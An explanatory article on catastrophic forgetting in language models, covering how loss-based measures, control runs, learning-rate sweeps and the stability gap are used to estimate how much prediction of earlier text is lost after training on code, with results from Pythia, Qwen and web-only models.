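# Catastrophic forgetting in language models: how much earlier text survives training on code

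## What does it mean for a language model to forget?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers train one by adjusting its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts a large collection of writing well. If they then train the same network on something different, such as computer code, its predictions on the original kind of writing usually get worse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference. The name dates from 1989, when psychologists found that much smaller networks lost nearly everything they had learned first. Language models seldom lose that much.

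In *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of work on training language models in successive stages, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) define catastrophic forgetting as a sharp decline on earlier tasks once training moves to new ones. New training can also improve performance on old tasks, which they call backward transfer, so the direction of the effect has to be measured. Forgetting in this sense concerns only prediction. A model that has forgotten English gives lower probability to English sentences, including ones it was never trained on. It may or may not have lost the underlying knowledge.

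### Predicting the next token

Before training, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks, or sometimes single bytes. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. At each position, the model uses the preceding tokens to assign every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The text already contains the correct next token, so nobody has to label the data, and Vassar College (2025) therefore teaches the method as self-supervised training.

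The usual score is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of T tokens, w₁ to w_T, Chen and colleagues give it as

L = −(1/T) Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

To compute a language model's loss on a text, researchers take the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, change the sign, and average over all the tokens. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Lower is better, and a model that gave probability 1 to every correct token would score zero. Held-out loss is the loss on text that researchers kept out of training.

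Suppose a text begins "By April" and continues with the four tokens "the", "ice", "is" and "gone". A model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4. The losses are 0.693, 2.079, 1.386 and 1.386 nats, which average 1.386. Now suppose someone trains the model on code, and the only effect on this sentence is to halve the probability of "ice".

| | Before code | After code |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "ice" | 1/8 | 1/16 |
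| Loss, nats per token | 1.386 | 1.560 |
| Perplexity | 4.00 | 4.76 |
| Bits per byte | 0.500 | 0.563 |

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A fixed rise in loss multiplies perplexity by the same factor whatever the starting loss, so a rise of 0.1 nats multiplies it by about 1.105.

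Bits per byte is the total loss, converted to bits (one bit is 0.693 nats), divided by the length of the text in bytes. The four tokens with their leading spaces take up 16 bytes, and the model's total loss on them is 8 bits before the code training and 9 bits after, so the loss rises from 0.5 to about 0.56 bits per byte. This measure is useful for comparing models with different tokenizers. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer tokens leaves fewer but harder predictions, which makes loss per token an unfair comparison. When a single model is compared before and after training on code, the tokenizer stays the same, so nats per token is enough.

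Loss shows changes that a count of right and wrong answers would miss. If "ice" was not the model's top guess before or after the code training, a test that scored only the top guess would show no change, even if the probability of "ice" had fallen.

### From input embedding to output embedding

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer uses each token's number in the vocabulary to select one row of a table, the input embeddings. That row is a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from the vectors at earlier positions, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their results to the vector. "Lower" layers are nearer the input and "upper" layers nearer the output, with no agreed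 line between them. Together, the layers form the backbone.

The top layer outputs a final vector, h. To predict the next token, the model takes the dot product of h with each row of the output embedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token. Each dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, giving that token a score. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Some models use the same matrix for input and output embeddings. Han, Song and Park (2026) ran experiments on both kinds of model in *A Deafening Silence*, using Qwen2.5-0.5B, which shares one matrix, and TinyLlama-1.1B, which has two.

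Training proceeds in small steps. At each step, the training program computes the loss on a batch of text and the gradient, which lists how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. It then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If the batch contains only code, the loss doesn't measure how well the model predicts English. The step adjusts the parameters to predict code better, and English prediction changes as a side effect.

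For a small step of plain gradient descent one can write the side effect down. Let g_code and g_text be the gradients of the loss on code and on earlier text, and η the size of the step. The loss on the earlier text then changes by approximately

−η (g_text · g_code)

If the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, their dot product is positive and training on code also improves the model's predictions of the earlier text. If they point in broadly opposite directions, the product is negative and those predictions get worse. If each domain depended on separate parameters, the product would be zero and training on one would not affect the other. Optimizers such as Adam rescale the step for each parameter, which changes the exact expression, but the effect still depends on shared parameters.

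*Episodic Memory in Connectionist Networks* (Kortge, 1990) describes the simplest case, a network with one layer of weights. Training this network on a pattern B doesn't change its response to an earlier pattern A if the two inputs are orthogonal, meaning their dot product is zero. Otherwise, the response to A changes, and more overlap between the inputs causes a larger change.

Training on code exposes some parts of a transformer to change more than others. The backbone processes every token of every domain. A row of the input embeddings receives a gradient only when its own token occurs in the batch, so the row for a word that never appears in code changes little. For the output embeddings, however, Han and colleagues give the gradient for the row of token t as (pₜ − 1)h if t is the correct next token and pₜh if it isn't, where pₜ is the probability that the model gave t and h is the final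 hidden state. A gradient step therefore moves the correct row towards h and every other row away from it, including the rows of words that never appear in code.

### Sums, word lists and patterns

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen ran into the problem in 1989 while trying to model how people learn arithmetic. Their tiny network had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units, according to Hetherington and Seidenberg's *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (1989). Each digit switched on three neighbouring units in a bank of twelve, so 3 and 4, for example, shared two units. Four more input units indicated the operation.

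McCloskey and Cohen first trained the network on the seventeen "ones" sums, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9, until it answered all of them correctly. Then they trained it on the seventeen "twos" sums and kept testing it on the ones. According to Hetherington and Seidenberg, accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one pass through the twos and to 30% after two. According to a later review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), it fell to 20% within five passes, 1% after ten, and zero by the fifteenth.

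The order of training caused the forgetting, not a lack of capacity. When McCloskey and Cohen mixed all the single-digit sums together from the start, the same network learned them.

Hetherington and Seidenberg repeated the experiment with sixteen sums in each set and saw a similar collapse, with correct answers falling from 16 to 8.6 after one pass and 2.8 after five. They then retrained the network on the ones, mixed with some new sums. Three passes brought the ones from 12.5% correct back to 86.3%, faster than the network learned the new sums, so the weights must still have kept some useful information. They concluded that strict blocks of training, which children rarely get, made the problem look more general than it is.

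McCloskey and Cohen also borrowed a task from human memory research. In 1959 Barnes and Underwood had asked people to learn pairs made of a nonsense syllable and an adjective ("dax" with "regal"), and then to learn new adjectives for the same syllables. People forgot the first list gradually and could still recall more than half of it once they knew the second. The network had lost almost all of the first list before it got anything right on the second.

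In *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, Ratcliff (1990) studied recognition, the ability to tell whether one has met an item before, rather than recall. He trained neural networks to reproduce each input pattern as output and counted a close match as recognition. When trained on items one after another, as in a memory experiment, the networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. Unlike people, they also did not get steadily better at telling studied items from new ones as training went on.

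The severity of the forgetting depended partly on incidental choices. Kortge plotted Ratcliff's results for eight items beside those of a very similar network and found much more forgetting in Ratcliff's. Kortge thought the difference was probably due to the range of the units' activations and to smaller starting weights, neither of which has anything to do with the items. This is a reason for caution about any single figure for how much networks forget.

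### Stability against plasticity

These results reflect an older problem, the stability-plasticity dilemma. *Adaptive Resonance Theory* (Carpenter and Grossberg, 1986) describes two demands on any system that learns to recognise things. It must be plastic enough to learn about significant new events, and stable enough that irrelevant or often repeated ones don't wear away what it has already learned. Either demand is easy to meet alone. For example, a network with fixed parameters is perfectly stable but can't learn anything new.

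French (1997), in *Pseudo-recurrent connectionist networks*, places lookup tables and ordinary neural networks at opposite ends of this range. A lookup table stores each entry in its own cell. Adding the entry for "dax" changes no other cell, so nothing old suffers. But the table has no answer for a key that nobody has entered, and a misspelt key is as useless as an unknown one. A network can handle both, because it stores what it has learned in weights that many inputs use together, and an unfamiliar input that resembles familiar ones gets a sensible response. Those are the same weights that new training disturbs. (Some recent transformers have a large memory table attached to the backbone, partly in the hope of getting some of each.)

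In the 1990s, several researchers tried to make networks more like the table by having different inputs activate different hidden units. French's 1999 review reports that these sparse codes reduced forgetting but also made networks worse at generalising to new examples.

The same review describes a more encouraging result by McRae and Hetherington, who found that catastrophic interference disappears from later learning if the domain has a lot of internal structure and the network has already trained on a random sample of it. The intuition is that new examples then look much like old ones and require little change. This probably helps explain why language models forget less dramatically than the arithmetic networks did, because language is highly structured and a model has trained on an enormous sample of it before any further training begins. The protection should weaken, though, when the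 new material comes from a different domain.

### Why code makes a good test

The statistics of code differ partly from those of the earlier text, but the training task is the same. The model still predicts the next token and is still scored by cross-entropy, so a rise in loss on the earlier text can't come from a new answer format or a new set of labels.

Token frequencies are the easiest difference to count. For each of several new corpora, Han and colleagues listed the tokens that occur fewer than 1,000 times as the correct next token. They then measured how often these tokens are the correct next token in held-out text from other domains. With the Pythia tokenizer, the share was 33.9% when the new corpus was mathematics, 55.9% for code and 63.2% for Korean. With Qwen's tokenizer, the shares were 50.6%, 52.5% and 61.3%. The held-out text differs somewhat from case to case, and for code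 it appears to include Korean, so the share for English alone is probably lower. Even so, a model training on code gets little practice at producing a large part of the vocabulary used in its earlier text.

Code also differs from prose in structure. Brackets have to close, indentation carries meaning, and a variable name has to be repeated exactly, perhaps hundreds of tokens after its first use. Familiar words are also followed by different tokens. In English, "return" often precedes "to" or "home", but in a Python program the next token is more likely to be a variable name or "None". For words like these, training on code directly changes predictions that the model also needs for prose, and the model can distinguish the two uses only by the surrounding context.

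But code also contains a lot of English, in comments, documentation and names. A function called count_words, with a note above it to ignore empty lines, is easier to predict for a model trained on English. What the model learned from text can therefore help it predict code, and the comments continue its training on English, though this English is narrow and technical and presumably does less to preserve performance on fiction or conversation. Training on a second corpus of English prose might cause too little forgetting to measure clearly, while Korean shares much less vocabulary with English than code does. Code is likely to produce both interference and transfer, and the change in held-out loss measures their net effect.

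However, code is not always new to the model. The Pythia models' original training data already included code, and Han and colleagues drew held-out code from it. Training such a model only on code narrows the mixture it was trained on before. To make code a new domain, an experimenter has to train a model from scratch on text with the code filtered out, and even then some fragments will probably remain.

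## How is retention measured before, during and after training on code?

The basic measure of forgetting is the change in a model's held-out loss on text, recorded before training on code and again afterward on the same text. Two teams that start with the same model and code could still report very different amounts of forgetting if one uses a higher learning rate, trains for longer or averages the loss over different kinds of text.

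### The protocol and its formulas

A full experiment has six steps.

1. Set aside a test set of text and a test set of code before any training begins, and keep both out of every later phase.
2. Measure the loss on both sets just before the code phase.
3. Train on code and measure both losses at checkpoints, close together at first and further apart later.
4. Measure both losses again at the end of the code phase.
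5. Return to training on text, and count the tokens it takes to bring the text loss back to its value in step 2.
6. Take a copy of the model from step 2 and train it on more text instead of code, with the same number of tokens and the same learning rates. This copy is the control.

The test sets need to be large. Yıldız, Punia and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Continual Pretraining in Large Language Models*, used more than a million tokens for each domain. If the losses on single tokens were independent and had a standard deviation of 3 nats, the average over a million tokens would have a standard error of 0.003 nats. Tokens from one document are not independent, so the real error is larger, but testing on the same passages before and after training cancels much of it.

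The sets also have to stay separate from the training data. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut their data into blocks of 4,096 tokens and gave each block a hash, a short code computed only from its contents. They used the hashes to hold out the same 1% of blocks from every source. Matching hashes identify only exact copies, so near-duplicates need a separate search.

Let L_text(n) and L_code(n) be the two held-out losses after n tokens of code, and N the length of the code phase. Then

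forgetting: F = L_text(N) − L_text(0)

learning: G = L_code(0) − L_code(N)

peak forgetting: P = max over n of L_text(n) − L_text(0)

Relearning savings compare two amounts of text training. Let r be the number of tokens counted in step 5. Let s be the number that the original training took to bring the text loss down over the same stretch, from L_text(N) to L_text(0), the first time. The savings are

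S = 1 − r/s

If the first descent took 40 billion tokens and the return takes 4 billion, S is 0.9. The comparison is fair only if the learning rates were similar on both occasions. (What high savings say about the state of the model is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

Backward transfer comes from research on continual learning, in which models train on one task after another. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, test a model on all T tasks each time it finishes one, and write R_i,j for its accuracy on task j after training on task i. Their definition is

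BWT = (1/(T−1)) Σ (R_T,i − R_i,i), summed over i = 1 to T−1

Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on each earlier task from the end of that task's training to the end of the whole sequence. With a single earlier domain, and with loss in place of accuracy, it equals −F, where the sign changes because a lower loss is better.

Studies measure the change from different starting points. Yıldız and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on 159 domains in turn and compared later perplexities with those of the original model, before training on any of the domains. When the domains came in order of similarity, the smallest model's perplexity averaged 27.90 before this training, 19.46 just after training on each domain and 27.52 at the end of the sequence. The final model was therefore slightly better than the original, but it had lost about 95% of the average improvement measured just after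 training on each domain.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a model has a text loss of 3.00 nats before the code phase. The loss rises to 3.45 during the phase and falls to 3.30 by the end. The control, trained on the same number of extra tokens of text, has a loss of 2.95.

| | Text loss, nats per token | Perplexity | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before code | 3.00 | 20.1 | – |
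| Worst checkpoint | 3.45 | 31.5 | +0.45 |
| End of code | 3.30 | 27.1 | +0.30 |
| Control | 2.95 | 19.1 | −0.05 |

Forgetting is 0.30 nats and peak forgetting is 0.45. Since e^0.30 is about 1.35, perplexity rises by 35% between the start and the end.

The gap to the control is 3.30 − 2.95, or 0.35 nats. It is larger than the forgetting, which is 0.30 nats, because the control went on improving. The forgetting is how much worse the model has become at predicting text, while the gap is how much worse it is than if it had trained on text instead of code for those tokens. The gap also excludes side effects of restarting training, such as any increase in loss caused by raising the learning rate again, because they affect the control too. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) used a control of this kind. Some of its models moved to a mixture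 containing code partway through pretraining, while the control continued on C4, a corpus of web text, for the same number of tokens and with all other settings the same.

The 0.30-nat increase in loss is about 4% of the model's original advantage over uniform guessing. A model that guessed uniformly among 50,000 tokens would have a loss of ln 50,000, or 10.82 nats, and the model in the example was 7.82 nats better than that before the code phase.

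A 0.30-nat rise in loss is a 35% rise in perplexity but only a 4% loss of the 7.82 nats gained over uniform guessing. The second figure is small partly because uniform guessing is a very weak baseline, and a model can gain a large part of the 7.82 nats just by learning which tokens are common. Loss also falls more slowly as pretraining goes on, so the last 0.30 nats may have taken a large share of the training run. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) therefore converts forgetting into a compute multiplier. A multiplier of 90% means that the model now predicts the earlier text as well as if it had pretrained on 10% fewer tokens. This is probably the most informative relative measure, though it requires knowing how loss falls with pretraining tokens for that kind of model.

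### The learning-forgetting frontier

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) points out that leaving a model unchanged minimises forgetting. For example, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a separate small network for each of twenty rotated-digit recognition tasks. Backward transfer was zero because no network trained on a second task, but average accuracy was only 56%. Their own method, which trained one network on all the tasks, reached 86%. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) similarly warns about methods that hold back learning on the current task.

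Forgetting should therefore be reported alongside learning, but even the two numbers together can mislead. Suppose, again with invented figures, that method A lowers the code loss to 1.20 with 0.30 nats of forgetting, and method B lowers it to 1.50 with 0.15. These results don't show which method forgets less at the same code loss, because A might have reached 1.50 with only 0.10 nats of forgetting if it had used a lower learning rate or fewer steps.

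Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, deal with this by training the same starting model under many settings and plotting every result, with loss on the new data along one axis and loss on the pretraining data along the other. The Pareto frontier consists of the runs that no other run beats on both. In the notation above, the least forgetting at a code loss of c or better is

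F*(c) = min { F : L_code(N) ≤ c }

where the minimum is over all the runs.

One experiment compared two models of 60 million parameters, fine-tuned on StarCoder, a large collection of source code, at learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻². One model had ordinary pretraining, and the other was pretrained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that looks for parameter values around which small changes barely raise the loss. At the same code loss, text loss had risen by about 0.5 nats in the first model and 0.1 in the second. Across the paper's experiments, the sharpness-aware models had similar or slightly worse text loss before fine-tuning, so choosing a model by that figure alone could easily have meant picking the one that would forget more.

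Plotting the final text loss as well as its increase is useful when two models start from different losses, because the model that forgets less can still be worse at text.

Marek and colleagues use a simpler version that compares models at one point on the curve. They train every model to the same target loss on the new domain, then compare losses on the old one. A run that hasn't reached the target after 100 passes through the data counts as a failure. The results have to include these failures, because strong protection against forgetting can prevent a small model from ever reaching the target.

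The choice of learning rates has changed one prominent finding. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. They trained Llama-2-7B on Python code, among other data, and found that LoRA learned less and forgot less. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduces this result when each method uses only the learning rate at which it learns best, but a sweep over learning rates reverses it. At lower rates, ordinary fine-tuning also learns less and forgets less, and for every LoRA run, some ordinary run learns more and forgets less.

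Marek and colleagues trained on mathematics and also found that LoRA learned less and forgot more. But they used the same low learning rate, 10⁻⁵, for every method. In Han and colleagues' experiments, the best rate for LoRA was ten times the best rate for ordinary fine-tuning, so using the same rate for both probably put LoRA at a disadvantage.

The frontier is a minimum over runs, so a method looks better the more settings its supporters try. A fair comparison tries the same number of settings for each method. The frontier also depends on hindsight. Thede and colleagues call picking the best point from a sweep an oracle-like choice, because someone who can do only one training run has to choose the settings beforehand.

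### The stability gap

In the worked example, text loss peaked partway through the code phase, when forgetting reached 0.45 nats. An experimenter who measured only at the start and end would miss this peak and report forgetting of 0.30 nats.

In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) call this pattern the stability gap, in which performance on earlier tasks falls sharply when training on a new task begins and then partly recovers. They trained image classifiers on sequences of tasks, using replay, which mixes a small store of earlier examples into later training. They tested the classifiers after every update instead of only after each task, which was the usual practice.

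De Lange and colleagues trained a network on a sequence of twenty tasks, and its final accuracy across all of them averaged 32.9%. They also recorded the lowest accuracy that each earlier task reached at any time after its own training. This minimum averaged 0.5%, so the network had at some point lost almost all its ability on a typical earlier task before regaining some of it. When they tested only once every 1,000 updates, the average minimum was 3.6%, because the tests missed the lowest points. Peak forgetting is the equivalent measure for loss. For data with no clear boundary between domains, they also define windowed forgetting, the largest fall within a fixed number of consecutive tests.

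They explain this by splitting the gradient into two parts, one that improves the new task and one that preserves the old ones. At the switch, the network already fits the old data well, so the preserving part is close to zero and the first updates almost entirely improve the new task. As performance on the old tasks gets worse, the preserving part grows and brings it back up. According to *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023), the gap appears even when the network replays all of its earlier data. A more gradual switch may help. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026), changing gradually from one image task to the next made the drop much smaller.

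This may not fully carry over to a language model that trains only on code. The explanation assumes that something in the training still pulls the model towards the old tasks, and pure code training includes no replay. Any recovery would have to come from English inside the code files, from skills that both domains use, or from a falling learning rate. There may be no recovery, in which case the loss is highest at the end and P equals F.

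The nearest evidence comes from *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, in which Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained OpenLlama-3B on 50 billion tokens of medical web text. Accuracy on medical questions fell over the first 5 billion tokens and then recovered to above its starting level. Accuracy on common-sense questions also fell and then began to recover. The researchers tested only once every 5 billion tokens, so they could have missed a deeper, shorter fall. Medical web text is also much closer to ordinary pretraining data than code is. None of these experiments followed held-out text loss through a code phase, so a stability gap there is plausible but not established.

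Testing on a million tokens after every update would be slow. De Lange and colleagues used 1,000 examples per task for their frequent tests. During training on code, one could test on a small fixed sample of text after updates 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and use the full test set only at a few widely spaced checkpoints.

A checkpoint from the middle of a run is also not comparable with the end of a finished run, because the learning rate schedule affects loss. Most schedules raise the learning rate at the start, keep it high and then lower it towards the end. Loss usually drops during that last stage because smaller steps let the parameters settle, so part of the apparent recovery from 3.45 to 3.30 in the example could be due to the schedule. Researchers can copy the checkpoint and train the copy briefly with a falling learning rate before measuring it, or compare the checkpoint with the control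 at the same step. Han and colleagues took checkpoints from runs that had not yet lowered their learning rates, and compared each run only with itself.

### Which text and which code?

The English in code files can act as accidental replay, and even a small amount may reduce forgetting. When Han and colleagues mixed 1% of earlier-domain data into training on Korean, forgetting fell by 28% in Qwen2.5-0.5B and by 38% in OLMo-2-1B. Comments and documentation can easily make up more than 1% of a code corpus. Such narrow English may protect less than the original text would, but a difference in the amount of commentary alone could still make two corpora cause different amounts of forgetting.

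Comments in the code also affect the measure of learning, since part of the fall in code loss may come from predicting them better. An experimenter can score comments and program statements separately, and can repeat the training with the comments removed. The held-out text also needs to be checked for programming tutorials, because improvement on any it contains would hide some of the decline on the other text.

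Averages over several old domains can hide losses in the same way. Suppose the loss rises by 0.30 nats on prose and falls by 0.20 on mathematics. The average rise is only 0.05. Thede and colleagues avoid this by counting any improvement as zero:

F_val = Σ w_d · max(0, L_after(d) − L_before(d))

where w_d is the share of domain d in the data. With equal shares, the example now gives 0.15. The cap introduces a bias of its own, however. Random increases count and random decreases don't, so a model that has not really changed will still get a small positive score. Reporting each domain separately avoids both problems.

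It also shows when two averages cover different texts. Han and colleagues compare several new domains and test each model on a pool that leaves out only the domain it trained on, so the average for the model trained on code covers different texts from the average for the model trained on mathematics.

Forgetting can vary widely even within one domain. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Forgetting in Language Model Fine-Tuning with Statistical Analysis of Example Associations*, trained OLMo-7B separately on many new tasks and measured how much each task raised the loss on each earlier example. They modelled each rise as the product of two numbers, one for how vulnerable the example was and one for how harmful the task was. This product explained 65% of the variation, and 74% in a version of OLMo already trained to follow instructions. In that version, though, the loss on some examples rose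 almost only after training on a few particular tasks, which an average would make look like a slight rise everywhere.

For many models the original training data is not public, and experimenters have to use a proxy, some other corpus that they hope resembles it. Thede and colleagues, for instance, used the pretraining data of NVIDIA's Nemotron models to measure forgetting in Alibaba's Qwen3.5. They also explain why this can go wrong. Let Δ be the change in the parameters, g the gradient of the loss on the test corpus before the change, and H the matrix that describes how the loss curves. For a small change,

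rise in loss ≈ g·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

At the end of pretraining, the gradient g is close to zero on the model's own data, so almost any change to the weights raises the loss. On a proxy corpus, g may be far from zero because the model has not fully learned that corpus. The first term can then be negative, and the proxy loss can fall while the model gets worse at its original text. In their experiments, their method's advantage over ordinary replay was smaller on question-answering tasks than on proxy loss, and they attribute this to the proxy.

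An alternative is to measure how much the model's predictions have changed, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original model's probabilities and the new model's. On any text, the divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. But it also counts improvements as change, and computing it requires the original model's full set of probabilities at every position.

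### Repeated runs

Training runs with different random seeds can give noticeably different results, because the seed controls chance factors such as the order of the data. Han and colleagues tested a change to the optimizer meant to reduce forgetting. When they trained Pythia-410M on Korean with three seeds, the change reduced forgetting by an average of 44% and increased learning by 11%. With six seeds and the same configuration, it reduced forgetting by 33% and learning by 7%.

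Thede and colleagues ran each condition once and warn against interpreting small differences between neighbouring points. They rely on patterns that recur across models and domains. Liu and colleagues averaged over five seeds, after tuning the settings for each checkpoint separately. The control model also needs repeated runs, because both models contribute noise to the gap between them.

### Loss compared with right answers

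Many studies measure forgetting with multiple-choice questions instead of loss. Average accuracy on these questions can hide forgetting, because a model that loses ten correct answers and gains ten others keeps the same score. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore count the individual questions whose answers go from right to wrong.

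Some of these flips are only lucky guesses that didn't repeat. Let a_pre and a_post be the accuracies before and after training, and k the number of options per question. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the options. Each lucky guess then corresponds, on average, to k − 1 unlucky ones, so the share of lucky answers before training is (1 − a_pre)/(k − 1). A flip by chance needs a lucky answer before and a wrong one after:

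F_chance = [(1 − a_pre)/(k − 1)] · (1 − a_post)

F_true = max(F_flips − F_chance, 0)

where F_flips is the share of all questions that went from right to wrong.

For example, a model might answer 800 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly before training on code and 700 after, with 150 answers changing from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 10 points, but 15% of the answers change from right to wrong. Subtracting the chance term, (0.2/3) × 0.3 = 2%, leaves 13%. The model could have forgotten at most the share it really knew, (k·a_pre − 1)/(k − 1), or 73%. Harmon and colleagues give an example with the same two accuracies and a raw figure of 10%. They say that the correction brings it to about 6%, but their formula gives 8%.

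The formula also assumes that guesses before and after training are independent. This is doubtful, because two versions of one model will often guess the same way. Fewer lucky answers would then flip than the formula predicts, and the correction would subtract too much. Harmon and colleagues also had the models generate answers with some randomness, which has the opposite effect because even an unchanged model would flip a few answers. Running the original model twice would show how many.

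Loss needs no correction for guessing, but it does not show which changes affect what the model can do. In Guo and colleagues' medical experiment, perplexity on medical text improved steadily early in training, while accuracy on medical questions fell. Thede and colleagues' method, applied to legal text, cut forgetting by 43% as measured by loss, but by only 27% as measured by accuracy on general tasks.

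Measured accuracy depends on the form of the answer. Harmon and colleagues report that a model specialised in code may respond to a question about who was US president and then continue with a block of code, which sometimes contains the answer. If the scoring program can't extract that answer, it marks the question wrong, and a change in format is counted as forgetting.

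## How much earlier text is lost after training on code?

In published experiments, training on code has raised the loss on earlier text by between 0.08 and roughly 2 nats. The smaller rise increases perplexity by 8%, while the larger multiplies it by more than seven and leaves the model poor at predicting ordinary web text. The learning rates in the two cases differ by a factor of about 33, which probably explains more of the gap than any difference in the code.

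### From 40 million to 400 million tokens

The most direct measurements come from Han and colleagues. They used AdamW to train fully pretrained models on a single new domain each time, usually for 40 million tokens, without mixing in any earlier text. For each model and domain, they tried learning rates between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³ and kept the one at which the model learned the new domain best. If two rates did about equally well, they chose the lower. For code, they chose 3 × 10⁻⁵ for the three models they compared most closely.

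They then averaged the rise in loss over held-out text from the old domains. For code, these were English, mathematics and apparently Korean. The perplexity column below is calculated from the loss.

| Model | Tokens of code | Learning rate | Rise in loss, nats | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 40 million | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.188 | 21% |
| Pythia-410M | 40 million | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.080 | 8% |
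| Pythia-1.4B | 40 million | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.083 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 40 million | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.181 | 20% |
| Pythia-410M | 40 million | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.325 | 38% |
| Pythia-410M | 400 million | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.270 | 256% |

The last forgetting figure for Pythia-410M is sixteen times the first, but the long run used a higher learning rate as well as ten times as much code. At that rate, 40 million tokens had already caused 0.325 nats of forgetting, so the higher rate and the longer training each multiplied the forgetting by about four.

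Some of the 1.27 nats may have been avoidable, because Pythia-410M learned code better at a learning rate other than 10⁻⁴ when trained on 40 million tokens. The best rate for 400 million tokens could be different. The result is unlikely to be due to chance, since three seeds agreed to within 2%.

Han and colleagues report only the average over the old domains, with no separate figure for English. The rise for English is probably below that average, because code files contain English comments and very little Korean.

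Training the same models on mathematics raised the loss on the other domains by 0.043 nats in Pythia-410M, 0.056 in Pythia-1.4B and 0.026 in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Training on Korean raised it by 0.657, 0.512 and 0.626 nats, respectively. The effect of code looks much closer to that of mathematics than to that of Korean.

However, the difference in learning rates exaggerates this contrast. The Korean runs used 10⁻⁴, the rate at which the models learned Korean best, which is more than three times the rate used for code. At that higher rate, Pythia-410M lost 0.325 nats to code, which makes Korean about twice as damaging as code, rather than eight times, as the first comparison suggested. For Qwen, code may even be more damaging than Korean. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, Qwen lost 0.181 nats to code and, in a separate set of runs, 0.137 to Korean, but these averages cover different old domains and are only roughly comparable.

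### Web-only models fine-tuned on Python

Pythia and Qwen had both been trained on code before these experiments. Liu and colleagues started from models trained on much less of it. They trained four models with the Pythia design, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, on 128 billion tokens of C4 web text. They then fine-tuned each on 5,000 Python examples from CodeSearchNet, a public collection of functions and their documentation. Four passes through the examples in batches of 64 take only about 310 steps.

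They prepared two other versions for comparison. In one, StarCoder code in many programming languages replaced 20% of the C4 text after the first 12.6 billion tokens. In the other, made only for the two smallest models, training used only C4 for 83 billion tokens and then only StarCoder. They then fine-tuned every version on the Python data, and the table gives the loss on held-out C4 text afterwards.

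| Model | Learning rate for Python | Web text only | 20% code | Full switch to code | Web text only, then LIMA instead of Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 1 × 10⁻³ | 6.15 | 6.03 | 6.11 | 4.12 |
| 160M | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.25 | 5.08 | 5.37 | 3.58 |
| 410M | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.03 | 4.61 | – | 3.18 |
| 1B | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.08 | 3.07 | – | 2.90 |

The paper does not include the C4 loss before fine-tuning, so the last column gives a rough substitute. It shows the C4 loss of the same web-only models after fine-tuning on LIMA, a set of 1,000 general instructions and responses. This fine-tuning was much lighter than the Python fine-tuning, with a fifth of the examples and learning rates between about a fifth and a tenth as high. It probably raised the C4 loss slightly, in which case comparing against the last column understates the forgetting.

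Fine-tuning on Python raised the loss on web text by about 2.0 nats in the 70M model, 1.7 in the 160M, 1.9 in the 410M and 0.2 in the 1B. The 70M model's perplexity rose from about 62 to 470.

These are very large losses for 310 steps. For the 410M model, Liu and colleagues used a learning rate thirteen times the one Han and colleagues used for a Pythia model of the same size. The learning rate may not explain the whole difference, because one model had already trained on some code and the other on web text. But it can't be a minor factor, since the 1B model had by far the lowest learning rate and by far the smallest loss.

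The 1B model's larger size may also have reduced forgetting. After fine-tuning, its loss on held-out Python was 2.17, almost the same as the 410M model's 2.15, so it learned Python about as well while forgetting perhaps a tenth as much. A fair comparison of the two sizes would also require training the 410M model at lower learning rates, which might have made its C4 loss much better and its Python loss only slightly worse.

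Training on a narrow set of English text can evidently damage web-text prediction as much as training on code. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the 1B model on SciQ, a set of science questions in English, at the same learning rate of 9 × 10⁻⁵. The C4 loss ended at 3.20, higher than after Python, though the model also trained for more steps because SciQ has nearly three times as many examples.

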